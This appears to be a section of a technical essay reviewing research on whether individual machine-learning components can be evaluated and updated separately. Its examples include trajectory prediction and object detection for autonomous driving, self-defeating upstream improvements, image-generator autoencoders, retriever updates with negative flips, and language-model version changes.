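*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight prediction models in a simulated car, each with two planners and in 50 scenarios per experiment. One planner, RVO, treats the forecasts as certain and plans only a short time ahead. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for how other road users will react. The standard accuracy score, *average displacement error*, is the average distance between forecast and actual positions. When calculated on recorded data, it had no significant correlation with driving quality for either planner. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with less accurate models, but this trend was not significant either.

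Tran and colleagues then measured the same error during the simulated drives and found that it correlated strongly with driving quality. They calculate that this change accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. It matters because the simulation is a closed loop, so if a car expects a cyclist to give way, it drives on, and the cyclist reacts to that. A recording contains only the cyclist's reaction to whoever was driving at the time.

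Prediction speed also affected driving quality. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, the simplest prediction model, which assumes that everything keeps its current velocity and takes about 1 millisecond to run, scored 0.753 for driving quality. Two much more sophisticated networks, which take 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616 and 0.637. When the planner had thirty times as long, the scores were almost equal, with 0.761 for the simple model and 0.753 and 0.742 for the networks. A contract would state how quickly the forecast must arrive, but an accuracy score doesn't measure this.

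Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the comparison with larger prediction models, a different simulator and two other planners. Again, better accuracy on recordings did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases a model with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well or better. They also found that consistency between forecasts from one moment to the next was important, whereas Tran and colleagues had found it only weakly linked to driving quality. The results may differ because Bouzidi and colleagues used planners that optimise a whole path, a type that Tran and colleagues had not tested.

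Better forecasts may also do little to improve a planner. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports tests of a planner called PDM-Closed on 1,118 scenarios. It scored 41.07 without any forecasts, 92.84 when it assumed that other road users keep their current velocity, and 93.80 when it received their true future movements. This planner therefore needs prediction, but replacing the constant-velocity assumption with perfect forecasts added less than one point. The gain was larger on 80 harder scenarios, where perfect forecasts raised the score from 42.52 to 46.96.

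The evidence for object detectors is more encouraging. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 16 detectors in the same simulated car, with the same planner, on 36 routes. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), combines missed objects and false detections and gives every object equal weight. Its correlation was 0.805 with the overall driving score and 0.903 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed, had slightly higher correlations, 0.852 and 0.907. Calculating these scores takes about four minutes per detector, compared with three days of simulated driving, so they are useful for choosing between detectors.

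However, they are less useful for approving an update. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and again at the end. This widened the range of quality and probably raised the correlations, whereas an engineer approving an update usually compares two good versions of one model. The researchers also calculated each detector's scores from drives in which it was running. That removes the mismatch Tran and colleagues found between recordings and driving, but the whole system had to be run first.

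### Do scores designed for driving work better?

Some researchers reply that scoring components is reasonable but developers have been using the wrong scores. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that standard scores count missing a distant parked car as heavily as missing a car braking just ahead. *EPSM* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches an intersection and its perception system fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left, causing a collision. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while a safety score based on the undetected vehicle fell from 0.74 to 0.04 in 28 frames.

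Philion and colleagues proposed judging detection errors by their effect on a planner. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given the objects around it. They then gave it the true objects and the detected objects in turn, and compared the two sets of predictions:

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position at time *t* | true objects) ‖ p(position at time *t* | detected objects) )

The sum runs over the next few seconds. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. PKL is zero if the detections are perfect and stays low if the errors would not change the car's path. In 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, 79% of 730 responses from online workers agreed with PKL. That supports the idea, but the workers were not experts, some misunderstood the task, and the researchers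 did not test PKL against closed-loop driving.

PKL does pick up differences that mAP misses. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that the two metrics broadly agree but diverge in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. One detector had almost the same mAP when the car was stationary (0.49) as when it was moving very slowly (0.51), but its PKL was ten times as high when the car was moving.

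Later studies compared scores designed for driving with simulated results. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combine NDS with a check that the detected outline, as seen from the car, covers the real object and is no farther away than the object. The combined score's correlation with the simulated collision rate was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for NDS alone. When they trained the perception part of a driving model with a related measure, the model's collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

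Wang and colleagues compared published results for complete planners. Across seven systems, they report a correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of values they print give about −0.14. Neither correlation is statistically significant. A different open-loop score, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving score across eight systems. The two comparisons used different sets of systems and different rules for the driving score, so the choice of open-loop score may not fully explain the stronger correlation.

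The following table shows the size of each correlation with closed-loop results, without its sign.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Usual score | Score designed for driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering networks | 0.39 | up to 0.65 |
| Liao and colleagues | Object detectors | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Object detectors | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
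| Wang and colleagues | Complete planners | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Schreier and colleagues are the exception. They tested two scores that, much like PKL, compare the planner's path given the true objects with its path given the detected ones. Both scores predicted driving performance less well than plain mAP did, so Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on planner-based scores alone.

A correlation of 0.9 across very different systems is also weak evidence about how two versions of the same system compare. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Checkpoints with better collision scores on recordings tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. The paper suggests that this is because the recorded traffic did not react to the car. Closed-loop scores also reflect things other than safety. Of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues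 compared, SafeDrive had the best collision score on recordings but came fifth in simulation, which they attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

Even an excellent correlation would not satisfy condition 3, since it indicates only which of several models will probably drive better.

### What happens when the planner changes?

Few studies have tested the same score with more than one planner. Tran and colleagues did so for prediction and found that the same adjustment to the score could help with one planner and hurt with the other. When they also counted forecasts for road users who had been partly hidden, the correlation between accuracy and driving quality fell by 0.22 with the RVO planner and rose by 0.16 with the DESPOT planner. Allowing each model several forecasts and counting only the best one raised the correlation by 0.70 with RVO and 0.45 with DESPOT. Measuring the error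 during simulated driving improved the correlation most with both planners, but it requires running the whole system, which component scores are meant to make unnecessary.

The evidence for perception is less direct. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) presents another planning-based score and compares it with PKL. The two scores differ on which perception errors matter, and the paper describes serious errors that PKL misses. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and warn that other planners might depend on different information about the objects.

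Some newer scores do not need a planner. The check that Liao and colleagues use depends only on the positions and outlines of objects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each error by how hard the car would have to work to avoid a collision. Engineers can keep using such scores after replacing the planner, but they would have to measure the correlation with collisions again, because it was measured on cars driven by a particular planner.

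*Measuring What Matters* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining a prediction model's driving performance in terms of a fixed planner. Under that definition, the score applies to the model and planner together, so engineers who replace the planner have to score the prediction model again, even if the model is unchanged.

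## Can improving one model make the whole system worse?

The blender caption comes from a study of which part of a system is most worth improving. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) simulated better models by paying online workers to correct each model's output by hand for 1,000 photographs. For the detector, the workers removed words for things that weren't in the photograph and added missing ones. For the language model, they marked sentences that were badly written or described implausible situations, and the researchers deleted these. For the ranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions from 1 to 5.

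In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector reported a computer that wasn't there, and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The corrected word list left out the computer and gave the correct words a confidence of 1. The new caption was worse, describing "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear" although the list included no person. The language model gives a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the glasses entered the caption because their confidence score had risen from 0.63 to 1.

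Over the whole set of photographs, most corrections helped. The table shows the share of captions that most workers rated 4 or 5.

| Output corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

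The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. Correcting the activities (the verbs in the detector's list) lowered the share by 0.7 points, or seven photographs in a thousand, which could easily be chance. But correcting both activities and objects also gave a worse result than correcting objects alone. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which sometimes turned the right verbs into nonsensical phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

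Nobody retrained the language model or the ranker to work with the corrected lists, so the experiment does not show whether retraining would have removed the harm.

### Entanglement

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had already named the underlying problem in 2015. Their paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called it *entanglement*, which here means that models depend on each other, so changing one alters how well the others work. The paper first described the problem for the inputs to a single model, with the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to every other input. Adding or removing an input, or choosing different training data, may have the same effect.

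Entanglement also arises when one model's output is another's input. Suppose an upstream model's estimates are always slightly too high. A downstream model trained on them learns to compensate. If someone then corrects the estimates without telling anyone, the downstream model keeps compensating for an error that no longer exists.

Sculley and colleagues also describe *correction cascades*. A team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem, so it trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output. Another team later trains a third model to adjust the second one's output. Eventually the system may reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one of the models more accurate makes the whole system worse. The paper argues from engineering practice and reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

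### What counts as self-defeating

Retraining should fix the simplest of these cases, since a downstream model can learn that its inputs are no longer too high. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether retraining always works. They call an update a *self-defeating improvement* if the new upstream model does at least as well as the old one on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test, even after engineers have retrained all the downstream models on the new outputs. The tests and the method for training the downstream models stay the same throughout. Engineers train each model separately, so the downstream models' mistakes don't affect how the upstream model learns.

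This definition is lenient toward modular updates, because it counts an improvement as self-defeating only if the system is worse even after engineers retrain the downstream models. Having to retrain them already removes the benefit of rechecking only one part. A retrained detector is a new model, and the evidence engineers gathered about the old one no longer applies to it.

### Three places where error can grow

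Suppose model *v* feeds model *w*. Wu and colleagues divide the avoidable error of *w* into three parts, which are easiest to follow as the gaps between four error rates on *w*'s task:

- *E*₀ is the lowest error that any system could achieve.
- *E*₁ is the lowest error that any downstream model could achieve with *v*'s outputs.
- *E*₂ is the lowest error that a downstream model of the chosen type could achieve with *v*'s outputs.
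- *E*₃ is the error of *w* as engineers actually trained it.

The avoidable error is then

*E*₃ − *E*₀ = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E*₃ − *E*₂)

The three brackets are, in order, the *upstream error*, the *downstream approximation error*, and the *downstream estimation error*. If an update to *v* makes the retrained *w* worse, at least one of these errors must have grown.

Upstream error grows when *v* improves at something *w* doesn't need but loses something *w* does need. For example, *v* might turn photographs into numerical descriptions that help to tell cats from dogs, while *w* uses the descriptions to identify breeds of dog. A new *v* could separate cats from dogs better by giving all dogs nearly the same description. This would erase the differences between breeds, and retraining *w* could not restore them. Wu and colleagues cite a real example from Kornblith, Shlens and Le,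 who found that some training techniques made image classifiers more accurate on their original task but less useful as a starting point for other recognition tasks.

Approximation error grows when the information is still there but *w* is too simple to use it. In an illustration from the paper, *v* places each example at a point on a plane, and *w* separates two classes with a straight line. A straight line happened to work for the old *v*'s less accurate positions. The new *v* puts the points closer to their true positions, where separating the classes requires a curved boundary.

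Estimation error grows when *w* could in principle use the new outputs but has too little data to learn how. In a second illustration, *w* can draw curved boundaries but has only six labelled examples. The update makes the best curve too complicated to find from six examples.

More training data can reduce estimation error, and a more flexible downstream model can reduce approximation error, but neither reduces upstream error. Engineers can't tell from the downstream score alone which of the three they are dealing with.

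### When two models feed a third

Another problem arises when *w* combines the outputs of two upstream models, *u* and *v*. Suppose, for example, that the inputs fall into four equally common regions, all three models are meant to predict the same label, and *w* receives only the outputs of *u* and *v*.

| Region | Correct label | Old *u* | *v* | New *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
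| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old *u* and *v* are each right in two of the four regions, which is no better than guessing. But the label is 1 exactly when their outputs differ, so *w* can learn this rule and be right in all four.

The new *u* is right in three regions, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. But *w* now receives the same pair of outputs, 1 and 1, in regions 2 and 3, which have different labels. It must get one of them wrong, so its best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, no matter how powerful it is or how much data it is trained on.

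Wu and colleagues call this an increase in *upstream compatibility error*, the part of the upstream error that arises because *v* is not the best possible match for *u*. Here, *v* suited the old *u* and was not updated when *u* changed. A different *v* that gave 1 in regions 1 and 2 and 0 in region 3 would restore perfect accuracy.

The example is awkward for certification because the new *u* is right in every region where the old one was right, so an engineer who compared the two versions case by case would find no regressions. But the old *u* was wrong in region 2, and *w* depended on that. Rushby's monotonicity requires a superior component to keep all the properties of the old one, but nobody would think to write this property into a contract. The problem arises when *u* improves without becoming perfect, since *w* could ignore v and copy a perfect *u*.

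An update can also harm the system by making two models more alike. If the new *u* were an exact copy of *v*, its accuracy would stay at 50%, but the best possible accuracy of *w* would fall from 100% to 50%, because *u* would add no information to *v*. Sculley and colleagues warned about this in systems that average several models, which often work well because the models make different mistakes.

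Wu and colleagues accept that such examples may seem contrived, but argue that real models often predict related things. For example, an advertising system might have one model that predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement and another that predicts whether they will buy the product. Since a purchase can only follow a click, the two models' predictions are likely to be correlated, and a downstream model may rely on the exact relationship between them.

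### The experiment with stereo cameras

To see whether self-defeating improvements occur in a realistic system, Wu and colleagues built one that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. They used KITTI, a public collection of recorded driving scenes. The upstream model estimates *disparity*, the distance by which each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, so a fixed formula can convert disparity into depth. An ordinary program then turns the depths into a cloud of 3D points, much like the output of a lidar. Separate models find the cars and the pedestrians in this cloud.

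The researchers trained the old version of the upstream model to minimise average error in depth, and the new version to minimise average error in disparity. They tested both on disparity error, which fell from 1.28 with the old version to 1.21 with the new one. They then trained new detectors for each version, using two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table gives average precision, where higher is better, for locating objects in three dimensions and for locating them on a map seen from above.

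| Detector | 3D, old → new | Bird's-eye view, old → new | 3D with true disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 50.34 → 49.30 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.79 → 42.77 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 38.51 → 31.47 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 50.49 → 48.29 | 62.16 |

This improvement in disparity lowered the detection score in seven of the eight comparisons. The last column shows that the detectors do benefit from better disparity in general, since perfect values raised every score by a wide margin.

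For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. Depth is a constant *C* divided by disparity, so a small disparity error causes a depth error of about

depth error ≈ (depth² / *C*) × disparity error

The same disparity error therefore causes sixteen times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10 metres. Training a model to minimise depth error thus puts more weight on distant points than training it to minimise disparity error. Within 20 metres, the new version reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres, the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most of the cars were relatively far away. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019), an earlier paper on the same kind of system, supports this explanation. It reports that switching from disparity error to depth error in training made distant depth estimates far more accurate and very near ones only marginally less accurate.

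That explanation can't account for the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances. Wu and colleagues suggest that the noisier points from distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like, which harmed detection at close range too. This would be a downstream error, either of approximation or of estimation.

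They checked by removing pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the detectors' training data. Updating the disparity model then improved both designs. Point-RCNN rose from 30.53 to 34.20 in 3D, and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14, with similar gains in bird's-eye view. This is good evidence for the explanation, but restricting the training data is a weaker remedy than these gains suggest. It had lowered Point-RCNN's 3D score with the old disparity model from 34.42 to 30.53, so the update only brought the score back to roughly where it started. And a car at 50 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop, so its detector has to recognise pedestrians farther away than that.

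### How much the experiment proves

The experiment covers one data set, one change to one upstream model and two detector designs. The car scores fell by only about one point, and each is a single figure with no margin of error, so differences between training runs might explain some of the fall. The drop of almost seven points for one pedestrian detector is harder to attribute to chance, but the other design showed no comparable drop. Wu and colleagues say that upstream improvements often help downstream models.

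The researchers trained the new disparity model to minimise the same error that they then tested, and depth error would probably have been a fairer test of its value to a car detector. One could therefore also reasonably object that the update was an improvement only by a badly chosen measure. This objection doesn't make separate certification workable, because the upstream model's developers would have to know the downstream models' requirements to choose the right measure. Those requirements differed here, since the car detector depended on accuracy at long range and the pedestrian test was about short range.

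If the disparity model's contract had guaranteed a maximum error for each range of distances, engineers would have seen the guarantee weaken beyond 20 metres and could have rejected the update. Condition 2 requires contracts of this kind. In the four-region example, though, a guarantee of accuracy in every region would not have stopped the harmful update.

### Later evidence from image generators

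More recent evidence comes mainly from image generators, where researchers have seen this conflict so often that they named it the *reconstruction–generation dilemma*. Many generators contain an *autoencoder* and a *diffusion model*. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers, its *code*, and can turn a code back into a picture. The diffusion model learns to produce new codes. Developers usually train the autoencoder first and judge it by how faithfully it reproduces pictures. They then train a diffusion model on its codes, so the downstream model is always fitted to the upstream one, as in Wu and colleagues' definition.

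Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, trained new diffusion models for each of 13 published autoencoders. On each of three standard measures of faithful reproduction, autoencoders that scored better tended to lead to diffusion models that generated worse pictures, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.85. A fourth measure had no significant correlation with the quality of the generated pictures.

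Xu and colleagues' explanation is that an autoencoder reproduces pictures most faithfully if it gives different pictures widely separated codes, which are hard to confuse. But a diffusion model creates new pictures partly by blending the codes of existing ones, and a point halfway between two widely separated codes may not decode to a sensible picture. They tested this by blending each picture's code with a close neighbour's and measuring how realistic the decoded results were. This score correlated with the quality of the generator at 0.82 to 0.92. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the harm is probably a downstream error, since a more faithful code should contain at least as much information about the picture.

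The 13 autoencoders had very different designs, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about the effect of updating one. *GuaVAE* (2026) gives a closer comparison, between an autoencoder before and after further training. The training made its reproductions less faithful, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 28.92 to 27.70. Yet a new diffusion model trained on the altered version had a lower error, as measured by FID, which is the statistical difference between generated and real pictures. Its FID was 19.30, compared with 39.31 for a model trained on the original. A team that began with the altered version and restored its fidelity would therefore improve the autoencoder by this measure but double the diffusion model's error.

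Better reproduction does not always lead to worse generation. *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) describes earlier work in which larger codes kept improving reproduction, while generation improved at first and then declined. But *RecTok* (2025) presents a design in which generation keeps improving as the codes grow. Whether the system got worse can also depend on how researchers evaluate the final pictures. In *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025), the version with the most faithful reproductions did worse on generation benchmarks, but its pictures had finer textures.

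In other kinds of system, a better upstream model often helps. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), replacing the perception model in a two-stage system with a much stronger one substantially improved results on a visual puzzle test. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) found that using a smaller language model for either perception or reasoning usually made the system worse, although a smaller perception module did little harm on mathematics. Improving individual stages did not always help in chains of language models that nobody retrained. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), repairing the stage before a faulty interface did more harm than good on one mathematics test. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025), picking the best-scoring model for each stage did not raise overall success.

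The clearest gains came from large improvements, such as a much stronger perception model or perfect disparity. Routine updates tend to be much smaller, and a small average gain can more easily hide a loss that matters downstream.

### Training the models together

If separate training causes the problem, one remedy is to train the models jointly, so that training also adjusts the upstream model to reduce the downstream model's errors. Qian, Garg and colleagues did this in *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020), a year before *Fixes That Fail*, with the same kind of stereo system and the same data set. They first trained a depth model, then a detector on its outputs, and finally the two together.

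The final step was difficult because some detectors divide space into small boxes and record only whether each box contains a point. Moving a point slightly usually doesn't change this record, so the detector's error can't be used to work out which way the point should move. Qian and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no record with a smooth count that rises as points approach the centre of a box. The detector's error could then influence 70% of the depth values in an image.

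Joint training raised this detector's average precision on moderately difficult cars from 78.4 to 84.8, measured in bird's-eye view with a lenient overlap threshold. The gain for Point-RCNN was smaller, from 50.1 to 51.7, measured in 3D with a stricter threshold. Pedestrian detection also improved, from 21.3 to 24.9. Training each model separately for longer did not produce similar gains. A later survey, *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022), also reports gains from training depth estimation and detection together.

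The depth model's average error stayed at 0.728 for points within 10 metres and fell by less than 3% for points between 20 and 30 metres. Only about a tenth of the pixels in such scenes belong to cars, cyclists or pedestrians, and the improvement was mostly around their edges. Developers who judged the model by this average would have seen almost no reason to adopt an update that clearly helped the detectors.

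Joint training can also go wrong if it optimizes only for the downstream task. Qian and colleagues kept depth error in the training objective because otherwise the two networks could develop a code specific to that pair that no longer represented depth. The pair would then do well on its training data but much worse on new scenes. Image generators have a similar problem. *KVAE* (2026) describes research in which passing the diffusion model's error directly back to the autoencoder led to simpler codes, which were easier to model but produced worse pictures.

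Wu and colleagues doubt that joint training is practical in many large systems. A cloud provider may own one of the models and refuse to change it. The models may use incompatible software, or one may need retraining every few hours while another takes far too long to retrain that often. An upstream model may serve hundreds of downstream models with conflicting requirements, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

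Joint training creates a more basic problem for certification, because it changes both models and engineers have to revalidate both. If the depth model also feeds a pedestrian detector, adapting it to the car detector changes the pedestrian detector's inputs. A supplier could no longer use one safety argument to sell the same depth model to six manufacturers, because each would have trained it to suit a different detector.

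## What does updating one model do to the models left unchanged?

An engineer who wants to recheck only the updated module has to leave the other models unchanged. Suppose a company does this when it updates its perception model. The old version placed every car about 30 centimetres too far away, an almost constant error. The new version is off by only about 10 centimetres, but its errors are random and independent. The unchanged prediction model receives a list of objects ten times a second and calculates speeds from the change in position between lists, so the old version's constant error cancelled out. With the new version, two successive errors typically differ by about 14 centimetres, which over a tenth of a second looks like a speed of 1.4 metres per second, or 5 km/h. Parked cars therefore seem to move, even though the position errors are about a third of their previous size.

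The update leaves the data types, ranges and timing the same but changes how often the prediction model receives particular inputs. Such a change, compared with a model's training or test data, is called a *distribution shift*. The outside world often causes one, for example when snow falls or a new kind of scooter becomes popular, but here the update causes it. Wu and colleagues point out that a fixed test set does not prevent such a shift, because the test examples pass through the new upstream model before they reach the downstream one. They measured the harm that persisted after they retrained their car and pedestrian detectors, whereas an unchanged model has no chance to adapt to the update.

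*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which studies how to choose a model for each module of a system, assumes for the sake of analysis that a better model in one module never makes another module perform worse.

### How much can the downstream error change?

There is a general limit. Let *P* be the joint distribution, before the update, of the downstream model's input and the correct answer (the *target*), and let *Q* be the same distribution after the update. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one event:

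TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An event can be any condition on the input and target, such as "the list is empty and a pedestrian is present".

Now score each downstream output with a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The *risk* *R* is the average loss, and

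|*R*(after) − *R*(before)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The proof uses the fact that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds a threshold *t*, averaged over all *t* from 0 to 1. Because the downstream model is unchanged, the loss exceeds *t* on the same set of input-target pairs before and after the update. The probability of that set changes by at most TV(*P*, *Q*). This holds for every *t*, so the average loss also changes by at most TV(*P*, *Q*).

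Tightening the limit requires knowing something about the downstream model. In the earlier four-region example, the new *u* gives a different output in one region out of four, so the distance is 0.25. If *w* stays unchanged, it still outputs 1 exactly when *u* and *v* differ, so it is now wrong in that region. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, the full amount the limit allows.

Engineers can sometimes get a usable upper bound on the distance by running both versions on the same scenes, because the distance is never larger than the share of scenes on which the outputs differ. If two versions of a traffic-sign classifier disagree on 3% of photographs, an unchanged model that takes the classifier's output can lose at most three percentage points of accuracy, provided its other inputs stay the same.

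This does not work for a list of object positions, because two versions will almost always differ by at least a few millimetres. The share of differing outputs is then close to 100%, and the limit allows any change. Estimating the distance directly is no easier. A list of 20 objects with four numbers each contains 80 numbers, and dividing each number's range into ten steps gives 10⁸⁰ possible lists, too many for any test drive to show how often each occurs.

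Even the exact distance can mislead. If the old version rounded positions to even centimetres and the new one rounds them to odd centimetres, the distance is 1, yet the car would probably drive the same way.

The limit also depends on the targets, so engineers need labelled data. Suppose both versions give a confidence of 0.9 to 30% of their detections, but 95% of these detections are real objects with the old version and only 80% with the new one. A monitor that tracks how often each confidence score occurs would show no change.

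Interface checks are even less likely to detect the shift, because they examine one message at a time. They accept a list with no pedestrians as valid, even if the previous thousand lists had none either.

Even a very small distance can be too large for a safety requirement. Suppose engineers have shown that a downstream model fails on one input in a million. After an update with a distance of 0.001, the limit guarantees only that the model fails on at most 1,001 inputs per million.

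### Negative flips

Engineers usually count changed answers instead. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 85% | 5% |
| **Old version wrong** | 7% | 3% |

The gain of two points is the difference between the 7% of cases that improved and the 5% that got worse (the negative flips). Some researchers divide the negative flips by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 5.6% here. Given only the two accuracies, negative flips could make up anywhere from 0% to 8% of all cases. If the two versions made their errors independently, the share would be 7.2%.

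A downstream model may have passed its tests partly because the upstream model was right in that 5% of cases. The test results no longer apply to those cases.

The idea comes from research on classifiers and on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or pictures so that a computer can find similar items by comparing the numbers. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) traces the definition of a negative flip to Yan and colleagues in 2021. In 2020, Srivastava and colleagues had studied *backward compatibility*, which means that a new version keeps working with whatever relied on the old one. That same year, Shen and colleagues trained new embedding models whose numbers remained comparable with the old model's, so that the owner of a large picture collection did not have to process every picture again. People can also be the unchanged component. Wu and colleagues cite research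 by Bansal and colleagues on how people who work with a machine-learning system may perform worse after the system improves.

### A new search model with an unchanged reader

Irankhah and Arif's own experiment tests an upstream update fairly directly. Many question-answering systems have a *retriever*, which searches a collection for relevant passages, and a *reader*, a language model that writes an answer from them. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, a standard retrieval method that matches words, with each of three learned retrievers. They used three collections with 648 to 7,405 questions each, and counted a search as successful if it found at least one relevant passage.

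Every retriever that replaced BM25 was better overall, but each failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. With ten passages per question, one retriever raised the number of successful searches on a collection from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 and losing 63. Across all the combinations, the replacements lost between 1.9% and 12.4% of BM25's successes with ten passages, and between 8.6% and 37.5% with one. Small adjustments to BM25's settings lost far fewer.

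Irankhah and Arif then gave the passages to an unchanged small language model. On one collection, HotpotQA, the three retrievers had 125 to 156 negative flips each. Between 15% and 21% of these turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The share was low mainly because the model had already been wrong on most of these questions. Of the 79 it had answered correctly with BM25's passages, it got 76 wrong after the update.

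The comparison group suggests that counting flips may miss most of the harm from an update. It consisted of randomly chosen questions for which both retrievers had found a relevant passage, so the flip count recorded no loss. The reader still lost between 1.3% and 7.2% of these answers because the other passages had changed. There were over 6,300 such questions for each retriever, so these rates would mean roughly 80 to 460 lost answers, compared with 19 to 33 among the negative flips. The estimate is rough because it rests on two to nine lost answers per retriever. The reader also gained more answers in this group than it lost.

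HotpotQA questions need facts from several passages, which probably explains part of this. When Irankhah and Arif required the retriever to find every relevant passage, the share of negative flips on HotpotQA rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%.

### Language models behind a fixed interface

When a program uses a commercial language model through requests to a provider, the developer may only have to change the model's name in those requests to update it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the effect of doing this with three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 test questions, 50 times each, because a model's answer to the same question can vary. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When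 they shuffled the version labels, this method detected almost no changes.

| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
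| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores were neither nearly perfect nor very low, so these shares are probably higher than they would be in easier everyday use.

The 3.9-point fall in instruction following depended on how strictly the answers were scored. It was only 0.04 points when scoring ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the update, and a downstream program that tolerates such differences might be unaffected, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

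Developers also write prompts to suit a particular model. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how a company adapted its enterprise search application to newer models, quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. It warned that prompts written for other models might not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. If a prompt leaves out a rule because the old model inferred it correctly, the prompt relies on an unwritten assumption, so condition 2 fails.

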